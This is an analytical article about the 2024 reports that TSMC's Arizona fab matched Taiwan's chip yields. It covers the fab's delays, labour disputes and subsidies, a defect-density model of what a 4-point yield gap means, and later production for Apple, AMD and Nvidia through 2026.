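# The 2024 reports that TSMC's Arizona factory matched Taiwan's chip yields

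## Why the Arizona factory was in doubt before September 2024

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is the world's largest contract chipmaker. It manufactures chips designed by Apple, Nvidia, AMD and other companies. Since April 2021 it has been building a complex of factories, Fab 21, on the northern outskirts of Phoenix, Arizona. Bloomberg News reported in September 2024 that the share of chips that worked in trial production at the first factory was similar to that at comparable factories in Taiwan, and in October that Arizona's share was slightly higher. Before these reports, most news from the site was about missed dates and disputes with workers.

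### What yield measures

A chip factory is called a fab, short for fabrication plant. Its machines build many copies of the same chip, layer by layer, on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. Each copy is called a die until the manufacturer cuts it from the wafer and packages it. A stray particle or a slightly misplaced layer can ruin a die, so some are scrapped. Yield is the share of dies that work, so a wafer with 400 good dies out of 500 has a yield of 80%.

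A wafer costs about the same to process whether most of its dies work or few do. If processing costs $15,000 a wafer, to use an illustrative figure, each working chip costs $37.50 when 400 dies are good and $60 when only 250 are. The owner also spends billions of dollars on the building and machines before the first sale, and has to recover that money from the good chips the fab produces. The Bloomberg reporter MacKenzie Hawkins (2024) wrote in *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push* that the industry watches yield so closely because it largely determines whether a plant can pay for itself.

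The first Arizona fab uses N4, TSMC's 4-nanometre process. Chipmakers label each generation in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation that packs circuits more densely. N4 is a refinement of an older process, and Xataka On notes that it belongs to TSMC's 5-nanometre family. By early 2024 TSMC was already selling 3-nanometre chips from Taiwan. The engineers in Phoenix therefore had to reproduce a process that TSMC knew well, which is easier than perfecting a new one.

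Once a new fab's equipment is in place, engineers run engineering wafers to tune the machines and prove that the fab can make the product. Volume production, the regular output of chips for customers, comes afterwards. Bloomberg's two reports concerned the earlier, trial stage.

### From one planned fab to three

Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987 at the invitation of Taiwan's government. In an April 2024 report on the Arizona site, the online magazine Rest of World explained that the company had kept most of its production in Taiwan because it had steady government support, low operating costs and its choice of the island's engineers there. Its few plants abroad, one in Washington State and two in mainland China, made chips with older technologies.

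This concentration worried American officials. TSMC makes over 90% of the world's leading-edge logic chips (processors, as distinct from memory), according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with TSMC*, a U.S. Department of Commerce press release of April 2024. In the same release, President Biden said that the American share of world chip capacity had fallen from nearly 40% to close to 10%, and that the country made none of the most advanced chips. His commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had said that the United States bought 92% of its leading-edge chips from Taiwan, according to a New York Times article of August 2024 that Nenni reposted on a chip industry forum as *What Works in Taiwan Doesn't Always Work in Arizona*. China claims Taiwan, and a war or blockade could cut off nearly all of this supply. The milder chip shortages of the pandemic did an estimated $240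 billion of damage to the US economy, according to *Chips in the Desert* (Bue, 2026), a Stanford case study of the Arizona project.

Arizona officials made an unsolicited pitch to TSMC in Taiwan in 2013, and the first Trump administration began courting the company around 2019. On 15 May 2020 TSMC (2020) announced that it intended to build one fab in Arizona with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, at a cost of about $12 billion between 2021 and 2029. In the same announcement, TSMC called American policies to support investment "crucial to the success of this project".

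In 2022, TSMC moved the first fab from a 5-nanometre to a 4-nanometre process and added a second fab for 3-nanometre chips, which raised the budget to $40 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2024). In April 2024, TSMC (2024) announced a third fab and a total investment of more than $65 billion. By then, the first two fabs were due to start later than originally planned.

| Fab | Process, as of August 2024 | Original start of production | Start date as of August 2024 |
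|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
| Second | 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre | 2026 | 2028 |
| Third | 2-nanometre or more advanced | By the end of the decade | By the end of the decade |

### The delays and the dispute over their cause

TSMC announced the first delay in July 2023. Mark Liu, then chairman, told investors on TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that the fab was entering a critical phase of installing its most advanced equipment, and that there was "an insufficient amount of skilled workers" with the expertise to do it. He said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan for a short time to train local workers, and that N4 production would move to 2025. Gordon (2023), writing in Fortune the next day, gave the earlier goal as late 2024, so the delay at that point may have been a matter of months. Liu also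 called the original schedule "aggressive", which drew less notice than his remark about workers.

Bue reports that Aaron Butler, president of the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, a coalition of unions, wrote to the White House that TSMC's claims were "offensive" and "inaccurate", since local workers had been building fabs for Intel for decades. Butler accused the company of using a supposed skills gap as a pretext to bring in cheaper foreign labour. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since TSMC had to explain a delay to its shareholders and the unions had jobs to defend. Both could also be partly right, because a workforce with long experience of building fabs may still have too few people who can install the newest machines on a tight schedule.

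Safety was a second grievance. In August 2023 Governor Katie Hobbs announced that TSMC had accepted closer oversight from the state's safety agency and more training for foremen (Newsday, 2023). TSMC replied to its critics, in a statement that Nenni also posted on the forum, that by its own figures its rate of recordable incidents was nearly 80% below the national average. In May 2024 a tanker-truck driver died at the site when the hatch of an over-pressurised container blew off and struck him. Bue, citing a local television station, says the state fined TSMC $16,131.

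The company and the unions had formally settled their dispute by the time of the driver's death. Their joint statement of 6 December 2023, published by the Greater Phoenix Economic Council as *TSMC Arizona, AZBTC agree to workforce partnership* (2023), provided for union training programmes, openness about safety audits and incident records, and a joint committee that would meet quarterly. Its wording on foreign labour was loose. TSMC was "focused on hiring workers locally", but circumstances might require it or its suppliers to employ foreigners with specialised experience. Bue describes this as a commitment to send foreign workers only when the job required such experience, which is firmer than the text. He also states that most workers on the site were union members, but the Taipei Times (2023) reported 3,000 members of the council's unions, about a quarter of the construction workforce.

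The second delay came in January 2024, six weeks after the accord, when TSMC moved the start of its second fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, attributed this to the setback at the first fab, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Data Center Knowledge, *TSMC's Second Factory in Arizona Delayed as US Grants Remain in Flux* (2024). Liu added that overseas decisions depended on customers' needs and "the necessary level of government subsidy", and the company said that American incentives would help determine how advanced the fab's technology would be. TSMC was negotiating with Washington at the time, so it is hard to say how much the new date reflected engineering rather than bargaining.

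Bue's case study is more useful on the causes of friction than on dates. It opens in August 2024 with officials learning of a third delay, which news reports of the time do not support. The New York Times article from that month gives the first half of 2025 as the target for the first fab, the same date that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had given in October 2023. The chronology in the case's *Epilogue* (2026) is also unreliable. It puts the first delay in mid-2022, a year before TSMC announced it, and treats the January 2024 slip as a further delay to the first fab. It also has test production begin in late 2024, but the fab began to run engineering wafers in April 2024, as Wei told investors on TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024).

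Its comparison of the Phoenix site with TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, did much to shape opinion of Phoenix. TSMC built the Kumamoto fab in two years, starting in April 2022. Bue credits contractors who shared TSMC's assumptions about long hours and hierarchy, a permitting process that the government had tailored to chip plants, and more than $8 billion in Japanese subsidies. Kumamoto's speed shows that TSMC could build abroad on time, but it is weak evidence of how long a fab for advanced chips should have taken in Arizona, because Kumamoto is a smaller plant and uses processes between 12 and 28 nanometres, several generations behind N4.

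Bue also discusses federal environmental review, which can take years, as a threat to the timetable. That threat did not materialize for this project. Construction had started well before any federal award, and an October 2024 law exempted such projects.

### Managers and engineers

Besides the construction disputes, there were complaints from the engineers who were to run the fab. TSMC had hired about 600 Americans in 2021 and sent them to Tainan, in southern Taiwan, to train at Fab 18, its most advanced mass-production plant. Rest of World interviewed more than 20 current and former employees from both countries. The Americans described meetings and production guidelines in Mandarin, which some followed with translation software, and said that they mostly watched others work and seldom solved problems themselves. At least dozens left before the training ended. Taiwanese engineers found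 their American colleagues less dedicated and too ready to question orders.

The construction delay left trained engineers with no production line to run when they returned to Phoenix. Some worked remotely for Fab 18, with meetings late at night, and others supervised building crews. About half of the 2,200 employees at the site in mid-2024 had come from Taiwan. Richard Liu, who directed employee relations there, told The New York Times that the company could not keep relying on Taiwan to send people. By then, TSMC had trained its managers in communication and cut back on meetings. Thirteen former employees sued in 2024 over what they called an "anti-American culture", according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025). TSMC denied the allegations in court.

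In Rest of World's report, five former employees from the US said that TSMC engineers sometimes falsified or cherry-picked data for customers and managers, including data from testing tools and wafers. The former employees were unnamed, and their claim can hardly refer to yields in Arizona, where the first engineering wafers ran only that April. It is still a reason to ask who measured any yield that TSMC reports and whether a customer confirmed it.

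Observers disagreed about how much the friction mattered, and G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, gave conflicting assessments. He told Rest of World that TSMC had tried to make Arizona Taiwanese and that "it's just not going to work". But in *TSMC in Arizona*, an undated note for his firm's clients, he complained of "stereotypical culture wars" and described such clashes as a phase that a company must go through when it builds a fab in a new country.

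### The CHIPS Act award

The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories in the United States. On 8 April 2024 the Commerce Department and TSMC signed preliminary terms for up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for the Arizona site. TSMC also planned to claim a tax credit of up to 25% of its qualified capital spending. The grants would cover about a tenth of the planned $65 billion investment. The tax credit could be worth more than the grants. If half the investment qualified, a 25% credit would exceed $8 billion.

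The preliminary terms bound neither side. The department still had to examine the project, and it warned that the final amounts might differ. Political support for the funding was also uncertain. In June 2024 Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate for president, told Bloomberg Businessweek that Taiwan had taken the chip industry from the United States and criticised American funding for Taiwanese chipmakers. The award was therefore not yet final when Bloomberg published its two reports on yield, and both TSMC and the Biden administration had an interest in good news about the factory.

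The award became final on 15 November 2024, ten days after the election, with the grant and loan ceilings unchanged. The government pays out the grant in stages as the company completes construction, starts production and meets commercial targets, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with TSMC Arizona*. The award was the first major one under the act to become legally binding, according to a Bloomberg report that the department quoted in its newsletter *What They Are Saying*.

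### The doubt about efficiency

The best-known sceptic was TSMC's founder, Chang, who had retired in 2018. He said on a podcast in April 2022 that the American attempt to bring chipmaking home would be "a very expensive exercise in futility". He thought that the United States lacked manufacturing talent and that Taiwanese managers would struggle to supervise Americans, and he later estimated that making chips cost at least 50% more in Arizona than in Taiwan. In 2023 he said that a machine that breaks down at one in the morning is repaired the next morning in the United States, but at two in the morning in Taiwan.

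The delays seemed to prove him right. Hawkins wrote that they fuelled concern that TSMC might not be able to make chips in the United States as efficiently as in Taiwan. The delays could not prove this, because a fab that is late for lack of people to install its machines may still run well once they are in place. But a company that could not find enough skilled installers might also fail to find enough skilled operators, and the accounts of half-trained engineers gave some support to that worry. On the April 2024 call, Wei promised the same manufacturing quality and reliability in Arizona as in Taiwan once volume production began. The first fab was then processing engineering wafers, which were the earliest test of that promise.

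## What Bloomberg reported in September and October 2024, and how strong the evidence was

On 6 September 2024, Bloomberg (2024) reported that the yield of trial production at TSMC's first Arizona fab was similar to that of comparable TSMC plants in Tainan. On 24 October, it reported that Arizona's yield was about 4 percentage points higher. The two claims came from different sources, and the evidence that the yields were similar is stronger than the evidence that Arizona's was higher.

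### The September report

The September story relied on one person "familiar with the company", who asked for anonymity because the information was private. That person could have been a manager who had seen the fab's test results, or a supplier or adviser who had only heard about them. The story contained no yield figure for Arizona or Taiwan. TSMC told Bloomberg by email that the project was "proceeding as planned with good progression". It did not comment on yield, which it does not disclose.

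In October, Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC stock rallies on upbeat Q3 earnings* identified the Tainan plant as Fab 18. However, it referred to a "trial production rate" on par with Fab 18's, a phrase that could mean output as easily as yield.

Tim Culpan, an independent journalist in Taipei, gave a slightly less favourable account in Culpium's *Apple Mobile Processors Are Now Made in America. By TSMC*. It appeared no later than 19 September, when TechNode's *Apple becomes first customer of TSMC's Arizona plant* (2024) reported on it. Culpan wrote that Arizona's yields were "slightly behind" Taiwan's, though "basically, neck and neck", and that true parity was likely within months. His account hardly contradicts Bloomberg's, since "similar" can cover a gap of a percentage point or two. But it only partly corroborates Bloomberg's, because Culpan did not name his sources either and the two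 outlets may have spoken to the same people.

Unlike Bloomberg, Culpan named a product. His sources said the fab was making Apple's A16, the processor in the 2022 iPhone 14 Pro, in "small, but significant, numbers". The fab used N4P, a version of the 4-nanometre process, and TSMC's Taiwanese fabs used N4P for the A16 too. Culpan thought the Arizona fab might also be making other products.

### Wei's remark and Cassidy's webinar

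Wei made TSMC's first public statement that autumn about the trial results on the 17 October earnings call. He called the result of the engineering wafers "highly satisfactory with a very good yield", according to TSMC's *Q3 FY2024 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). He gave no number and did not say that Arizona had matched or passed Taiwan. His only comparison with Taiwan was to repeat his April promise about volume production. Analysts asked how the overseas fabs would affect profit margins, but none asked about Arizona's yield. The remark carries some weight because a chief executive has legal reasons not to mislead investors, but "very good" is too vague to test.

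Six days later, on 23 October, Rick Cassidy, a senior TSMC executive, spoke in a webinar held by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a US research organisation. The next day Hawkins reported that Cassidy had said the share of usable chips in Phoenix was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable facilities in Taiwan. Her source was "a person who participated", and her article paraphrased Cassidy instead of quoting him, so the claim came from a named executive but reached the public second-hand.

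Accounts of Cassidy's position differ. Hawkins called him president of TSMC's US division, while the Potomac Institute, which hosted the event, introduced him as chairman of TSMC Arizona on its event page, *Semiconductor Industry Voices* (2024). TSMC's *Executives* page listed him as senior vice president for corporate strategy development and co-leader of its Overseas Operations Office. According to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, he was president of the Arizona subsidiary from December 2020 to April 2023, when he became chairman. Hsiao, writing for the trade publication DIGITIMES Asia, adds that Cassidy was also the subsidiary's chief executive from April 2023 and that Rose Castanares became its president in October 2024. The title "president" may therefore have been out of date, but any of these posts would have given Cassidy access to the fab's results. He did not run the production lines.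 Another executive, Y.P. Chyn, was responsible for operating TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and abroad.

Cassidy also had reasons to present the results well. The institute said he had contributed to the decision to build in Arizona, and TSMC's CHIPS Act award was still three weeks from becoming final. In the same webinar, he said TSMC might expand further in the United States, depending partly on more government support, and mentioned early talk in Washington of a second CHIPS Act. That message suited the audience, because the institute's interests included planning for the distribution of CHIPS Act funds. These motives don't make the number false. An executive who only wanted to please could have repeated Wei's adjective, and a specific figure given to a group is easier to challenge than a private leak.

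A recording of Cassidy's talk would be the best check on Bloomberg's report. The institute broadcast the talks on Zoom from its own studio, according to Potomac Institute's *Event Series*, but neither that page nor the page for Cassidy's session has a recording or transcript. The session's page refers readers to Bloomberg's article. On 28 October the Potomac Institute (2024) called the yield claim one of the event's "primary takeaways", but then just quoted two paragraphs of Bloomberg's text. The institute had heard the talk and would probably not have promoted a report that misrepresented its guest, so this is modest evidence that Hawkins's source relayed the claim fairly. We can't tell from this whether Cassidy qualified the figure, such as by limiting it to one product or one month.

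A TSMC spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the 4-point lead, declining to comment directly on the event and referring Bloomberg to Wei's remarks of the week before. When TSMC made a public comparison in January 2025, it claimed only parity, and its *2024 Annual Report* likewise describes Arizona's yields as "comparable to our fabs in Taiwan". The 4-point lead depends on a listener's account of one talk. Cassidy probably said something close to what Hawkins reported, but it is much less clear what he was comparing.

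Other outlets left out or changed some of these details when they repeated the story. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 80% to 84% is 4 points but a 5% increase. Morales, in *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*, changed points to percent and attributed the remark directly to Cassidy, without mentioning the listener. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Achieves 4% Higher Yields Than Taiwanese Facilities* (2024) and Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan* also changed the unit. Silicon UK's subheading attributed the claim to TSMC, although its text mentioned Bloomberg's unnamed source. TrendForce's *TSMC’s First Plant in Arizona Achieves Early Chip Production Yields* (2024) kept the correct unit. If Taiwan's yield were 80%, the error would be small, since 4% more is 83.2% and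 4 points more is 84%. If it were 45%, the error would reduce Arizona's lead from 4 points to 1.8.

### What a gap of 4 points could mean

Neither Bloomberg report gave the actual yield in Arizona or Taiwan. They also did not identify the chip, its size, the number of wafers, the Taiwanese fabs being compared or the stage of production those fabs had reached. Without these facts, the 4-point gap could reflect a large or small difference in manufacturing quality.

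A simple model shows why. Engineers measure the cleanliness of a process by its defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. If defects fall at random, the average number on a die is its area multiplied by the defect density. A die works only if it has none, and the probability of that is

yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

where exp is the exponential function. A larger die is a larger target, so its yield is lower on the same wafer. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* gives a real case. TSMC's first 5-nanometre test chips had a yield of 80%, which sounds close to ready for sale. But AnandTech calculated that the same defect density, 1.271 per square centimetre, would leave only 32% of dies working on a phone processor of 1 square centimetre. (The simple formula gives 28%, because AnandTech used a slightly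 different one.)

The table applies the model to two die sizes. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of TSMC's yields. A die of 1 square centimetre is about the size of a phone processor. A die of 8 square centimetres is about the size of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with an area of roughly 814 square millimetres, according to *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025). Nvidia's later B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, made on a 4-nanometre TSMC process, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

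| Die area | Defects per cm² in Taiwan | Yield in Taiwan | Yield 4 points higher | Reduction in defects needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 0.10 | 90.5% | 94.5% | 43% |
| 8 cm² | 0.10 | 44.9% | 48.9% | 11% |
| 1 cm² | 0.05 | 95.1% | 99.1% | 82% |
| 8 cm² | 0.05 | 67.0% | 71.0% | 14% |

The density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre is realistic for this family of processes. *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) reported that TSMC put its original 5-nanometre process at 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020 and expected it to fall below 0.10 within months. Four years later the density in Taiwan may well have been lower, so the table includes 0.05.

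On a large die, Arizona could lead by 4 percentage points with about a tenth fewer defects, which would be a good but ordinary result for a fab with new equipment. On a phone processor, the same lead would mean that a trial line had eliminated between two-fifths and four-fifths of the defects that remained in TSMC's established fabs. If the figure concerned the A16, the only product Culpan had identified, that would be a remarkable claim. It would also imply very fast progress, since Culpan had put Arizona slightly behind only about five weeks before the webinar. It seems more likely that the figure covered other chips, or that the comparison was not strictly like for like.

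The model itself is a simplification. Real defects tend to cluster, and *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures*, a paper of January 2026, prefers a negative binomial model to the simple one for this reason. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) gives its formula:

yield = (1 + die area × defect density ÷ α)^(−α)

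Here α measures clustering, with lower values meaning more clustering. When defects cluster, several may land on one die and none on its neighbours, so more dies work. With α at 3 and 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield of the 8-square-centimetre die rises from 44.9% to 49.2%, while that of the small die barely changes. Two fabs with the same number of defects could therefore differ in yield by 4 percentage points on a large chip just because their defects are distributed differently.

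The number of wafers matters because yield varies by chance. The same paper uses an estimate that a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 640 dies of 1 square centimetre but only 64 of 8 square centimetres. If each large die has a 45% chance of working, the yield of a single wafer will typically differ from the average by about 6 percentage points, and the average yield of 100 wafers by only about 0.6. After six months of engineering wafers, TSMC had probably processed enough that chance alone was unlikely to explain a 4-point gap. But wafers that pass through the same machines in the same week share the same faults, so results from a short run could still be misleading.

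Yield also depends on what counts as a usable chip. Designers can build in spare parts so that a defect does not ruin the whole product. Cerebras, whose AI processor takes up a whole wafer, disables the small core containing a defect and uses the rest. A yield that includes partly disabled chips is higher than the formula predicts, so two fabs' yields are comparable only if both fabs apply the same rule to the same design.

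The largest uncertainty is the stage of production at which the Taiwanese fabs were measured. Cutress noted that chipmakers often compare a new process with the previous one at the same point in its development. TSMC did so again in April 2025, in a chart that aligned several generations by time relative to the start of mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. If Cassidy followed this practice, his "comparable facilities" may have been Taiwanese fabs in their own first months, when they had more defects than in 2024. A 4-point lead over such a fab would be unsurprising, because Arizona benefited from what TSMC had learned since. If he meant the current yield of Fab 18, the claim was far more impressive. Hawkins's paraphrase fits either meaning.

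### Why parity was plausible, and why it might not last

Parity with Taiwan was less surprising than the news coverage suggested. Most of the defects that lower a new process's yield come from steps that engineers do not yet fully control. TSMC had spent four years removing such defects from this family of processes in Taiwan, and Arizona could copy the corrected process. On the April 2025 chart, defects in the 5-nanometre and 4-nanometre generation fell faster in early production than those in the generations before and after it. TSMC attributed such improvements mainly to large volumes and a wide variety of products, which help engineers find faults sooner.

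The choice of product also helped. Tom's Hardware explained in *Apple's mobile chips are now made in the U.S* that a chipmaker needs to tune its machines on a design it already knows. TSMC had been making the A16 in Taiwan since mid-2022 with excellent yields. When a wafer of a familiar chip turns out badly, engineers can rule out the design and look for the fault in the fab. Many of the staff also knew the process from working or training in Taiwan. New machines may have given Arizona a small advantage over older fabs, though neither TSMC nor Bloomberg offered that explanation.

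The same conditions make a trial an imperfect guide to normal operation. During a trial, experienced engineers can examine a small number of wafers closely and stop a machine as soon as it drifts. In volume production, the machines run almost continuously, maintenance has to fit around customers' orders, and newly hired technicians do more of the work. Culpan wrote that output would rise considerably once a second stage of the first fab was complete, and TSMC would have to adjust each machine it added until it matched the rest. New customers would also bring designs the Phoenix staff had never processed, some probably much larger than a phone chip.

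Defects usually fall as a fab's output grows, as TSMC's chart shows, but that pattern comes from processes that were new when production began. Taiwan had already removed most of the common faults from the process Arizona started with, so there were fewer old problems left to fix as output grew and more opportunities for new ones to appear.

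## What TSMC has said and produced since

TSMC first compared the two sites publicly on 16 January 2025, after the Arizona fab had left the trial stage. Wei told investors that the fab had entered high-volume production on N4 in the fourth quarter of 2024 with a yield "comparable to our fabs in Taiwan", according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC shares soar; company updates Phoenix chip production*. Production began ahead of the early 2025 target and in 2024, the year TSMC had originally promised.

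The remark was better evidence of parity than either Bloomberg report, because the chief executive was speaking on the record about production for customers. But he gave no figure, and "comparable" could mean slightly higher or slightly lower, so the remark is consistent with both Culpan's "slightly behind" and Cassidy's 4-point lead.

Wei's statement also covered at most three and a half months of volume production. Apple dates the mass production of its own chips in Arizona to January 2025, according to *TSMC Arizona will make more than 100 million chips for Apple* (Caruana, 2026). The dates are compatible, since a wafer spends weeks in a fab before it yields finished chips, but they suggest that little output had reached customers when Wei spoke.

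### Later statements on yield

TSMC repeated the claim several times in the first half of 2025, in nearly the same words. Wei made it on the earnings call of 17 April, and it also appeared in the 2024 annual report and in TSMC's *Business Report* (2025), which the company presented to the shareholders' meeting on 3 June. The board's audit committee had approved the *Business Report* on 12 February, so the claim presented in June did not reflect any later measurement. Wei's April remark could have reflected newer results, but its wording had hardly changed since January.

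None of these statements said that Arizona was ahead, and TSMC does not appear to have said so in public since. TSMC was seeking American support, so it would have had a reason to publicize a lasting lead. But yields change from month to month, and a careful company might prefer to say "comparable" even if Cassidy's figure was right when he gave it.

Wei later stopped making the comparison in his prepared remarks. On the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), he discussed land and newer processes in Arizona but not the first fab's yield. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that the first fab had "successfully" entered volume production but did not mention its yield. His prepared remarks in July 2026 gave no Arizona yield either, and neither did his remarks of 15 October 2026, according to the Chinese transcript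 published by 张 in *台积电法说会*.

The age of the Arizona fab does not fully explain the omission. On the October 2025 and January 2026 calls, Wei still said the Kumamoto fab had "very good yield", although it had also begun volume production in late 2024. Arizona's yield may have slipped, or TSMC may have kept reusing its sentence about Kumamoto while it rewrote the Arizona passage to focus on expansion. The second explanation seems more likely, because Apple greatly increased its purchases from Arizona over the same period.

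TSMC publishes some yield figures. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a memory test circuit made with A14, the process generation after 2-nanometre, had a yield close to 90%. But that figure is for a process under development, and TSMC has given no comparable number for a product made in Phoenix.

### What the first fab makes

Three large American chip designers use the first fab.

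| Customer | Products | Start | Latest volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Unnamed chips for the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch | Mass production from January 2025 | More than 100 million in 2026 |
| AMD | Fifth-generation EPYC server processors | Ready to start in April 2025 | Not published |
| Nvidia | Blackwell AI chips | In production by December 2026 | Not published |

Apple is the fab's first and largest customer. In August 2025, D2P Magazine reported that the fab was making tens of millions of chips for Apple. In February 2026, Apple said it was on track to buy "well over 100 million advanced chips" from Arizona that year, significantly more than in 2025. Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, confirmed the February forecast at a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, and some outlets put the figure in their headlines, as in AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million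 chips in a year* (2026).

Apple has not said which chips it counts, so it is unclear whether they still include the A16, the chip Culpan identified in 2024. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) adds that one device can contain several chips and that the total does not show what share of Apple's supply comes from Phoenix.

Output on this scale proves that the fab works, but it is weak evidence of its yield. If each chip has an area of 1 square centimetre, a wafer holds about 640 of them, and Apple's 100 million chips would take about 13,700 wafers a month at a yield of 95%, or 18,600 at 70%. Both are below the 20,000 wafers a month that TSMC planned in 2020. TSMC does not publish how many wafers it processes in Arizona, so outsiders cannot calculate the yield from the number of chips. If the fab ran at the planned 20,000 and Apple took every wafer, a yield of 65%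 would be enough to make 100 million chips. Smaller chips, such as those for watches, would lower that minimum further.

TSMC shipped 12.9 million wafers in 2024, counting all its processes. By the same estimate, Apple's Arizona chips would need 1% to 2% of that number.

In April 2025 AMD said it was ready to start making its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Arizona, the first time its products would be manufactured in the United States, according to Reuters' *AMD set to produce its CPU chip at TSMC plant in Arizona*. TrendForce reported that AMD had already "brought up and validated" the processor there, meaning that chips from the Phoenix line had run and passed AMD's checks. AMD has not published production volumes.

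Nvidia's chips would be the most informative about defects, but there is little public evidence on them. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*, wrote that the site was already making wafers for Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, but did not say when production started or how much there was. Each of the B200's two dies is about eight times as large as a phone processor. If a Taiwanese fab had 0.1 defects per square centimetre and Arizona had twice as many, the simple yield formula would give a phone processor a yield of about 90% in Taiwan and 82% in Arizona, a difference a customer might tolerate. For a die of 8 square centimetres, the yield would fall from 45% to 20%. Large and regular shipments of Blackwell dies would therefore be better evidence of a low defect rate than the same number of Apple chips, though Nvidia could still use some dies with minor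 defects.

### What customers have said about quality

Customers have been positive but vague. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in May 2026 that production in Arizona was going smoothly (Miller 2026, *AMD's Strategic Bet on Domestic Semiconductor Production at TSMC Arizona*). David Tom, Apple's head of procurement, said "We're buying as much of the output of this fab as we can" (Phoenix Business Journal, *Apple to buy more than 100 million chips from TSMC’s Arizona fab*). Cook said the chips go into products sold all over the world, which suggests that Apple treats them as interchangeable with chips from Taiwan.

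These remarks, together with AMD's validation, are good evidence that the chips Phoenix ships meet their specifications. They don't show how many dies TSMC scrapped to produce those chips, because a customer can be satisfied with every chip it receives even if the fab's yield is mediocre.

Apple also has reasons to buy from Arizona that are unrelated to manufacturing quality, as the purchases are part of its pledge to spend $600 billion in the United States over four years. Still, Apple is unlikely to have increased its purchases from tens of millions of chips to more than 100 million if the first ones had caused serious trouble in its products.

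### Why each new process starts in Taiwan

All these products use a process that TSMC had already refined in Taiwan. On the January 2025 call, an investor asked Wei why the company did not take its newest process straight to the United States, and whether this was because of its "N-2" policy. Under that policy, the most advanced processes run only in Taiwan and plants abroad use earlier generations. Wei said the policy was not the reason. According to a translated report in The Asia Business Daily, he said mass production of a new process has to begin in Taiwan because it must stay closely linked with research and development.

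Wei's explanation makes engineering sense, since the people who developed a process are best placed to correct its early faults. It also serves Taiwan's interest in remaining indispensable, so Wei would have had reason to give it even if the engineering case were weaker.

TSMC has followed this order with its 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan, in the fourth quarter of 2025. In May 2026, AMD (2026) announced that production of its next EPYC processor, code-named Venice, was ramping up on that process in Taiwan, with only "future plans" for Arizona. TSMC's third Arizona fab is due to use 2-nanometre and more advanced technology by the end of the decade, although Wei said in October 2025 that the company was preparing to bring 2-nanometre production there faster.

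Arizona has therefore matched Taiwan's yields only on a mature process. TSMC has not used the factory to bring a new process up to a good yield. The company plans a research and development centre in Phoenix, according to Faisal, but it has not said that any process will start there.

### The next test: 3-nanometre production

The second fab will show whether TSMC can repeat the result in Phoenix with a denser and more difficult process. Focus Taiwan reported that in January 2026 Wei moved the fab's start from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged the company to speed up. On the October 2026 call, he said the building was complete, TSMC was installing equipment, and volume production should begin in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. That is still about a year later than the original 2026 date.

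After installation, engineers have to get the line producing working chips consistently, and each customer has to qualify its own designs on it. The first fab took between six and nine months to go from its first engineering wafers to volume production. At a similar pace, the second fab would run its first engineering wafers around the start of 2027, and reports about their yield could follow within months.

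Those reports could be easier to interpret than the ones from 2024, which did not specify how mature the Taiwanese fabs in the comparison were. TSMC is also building a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2027, only months before Arizona's. The two fabs will be almost the same age and run the same family of processes. If TSMC published their yields for the same product, the comparison would largely separate the effect of location from that of experience. Its record since 2024 suggests that it will describe the yields in general terms rather than publish figures.

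### The growth of the investment

In 2024 TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on three fabs in Arizona. It raised the total to $165 billion in March 2025. In July 2026 Wei announced another $100 billion, bringing the total to $265 billion, to build more fabs for 2-nanometre and later processes and more plants for advanced packaging, the step that joins several dies into one finished product. When an analyst asked about the schedule, Wei said it would depend on the market and that TSMC would probably build "four or more" additional plants, counting both fabs and packaging plants.

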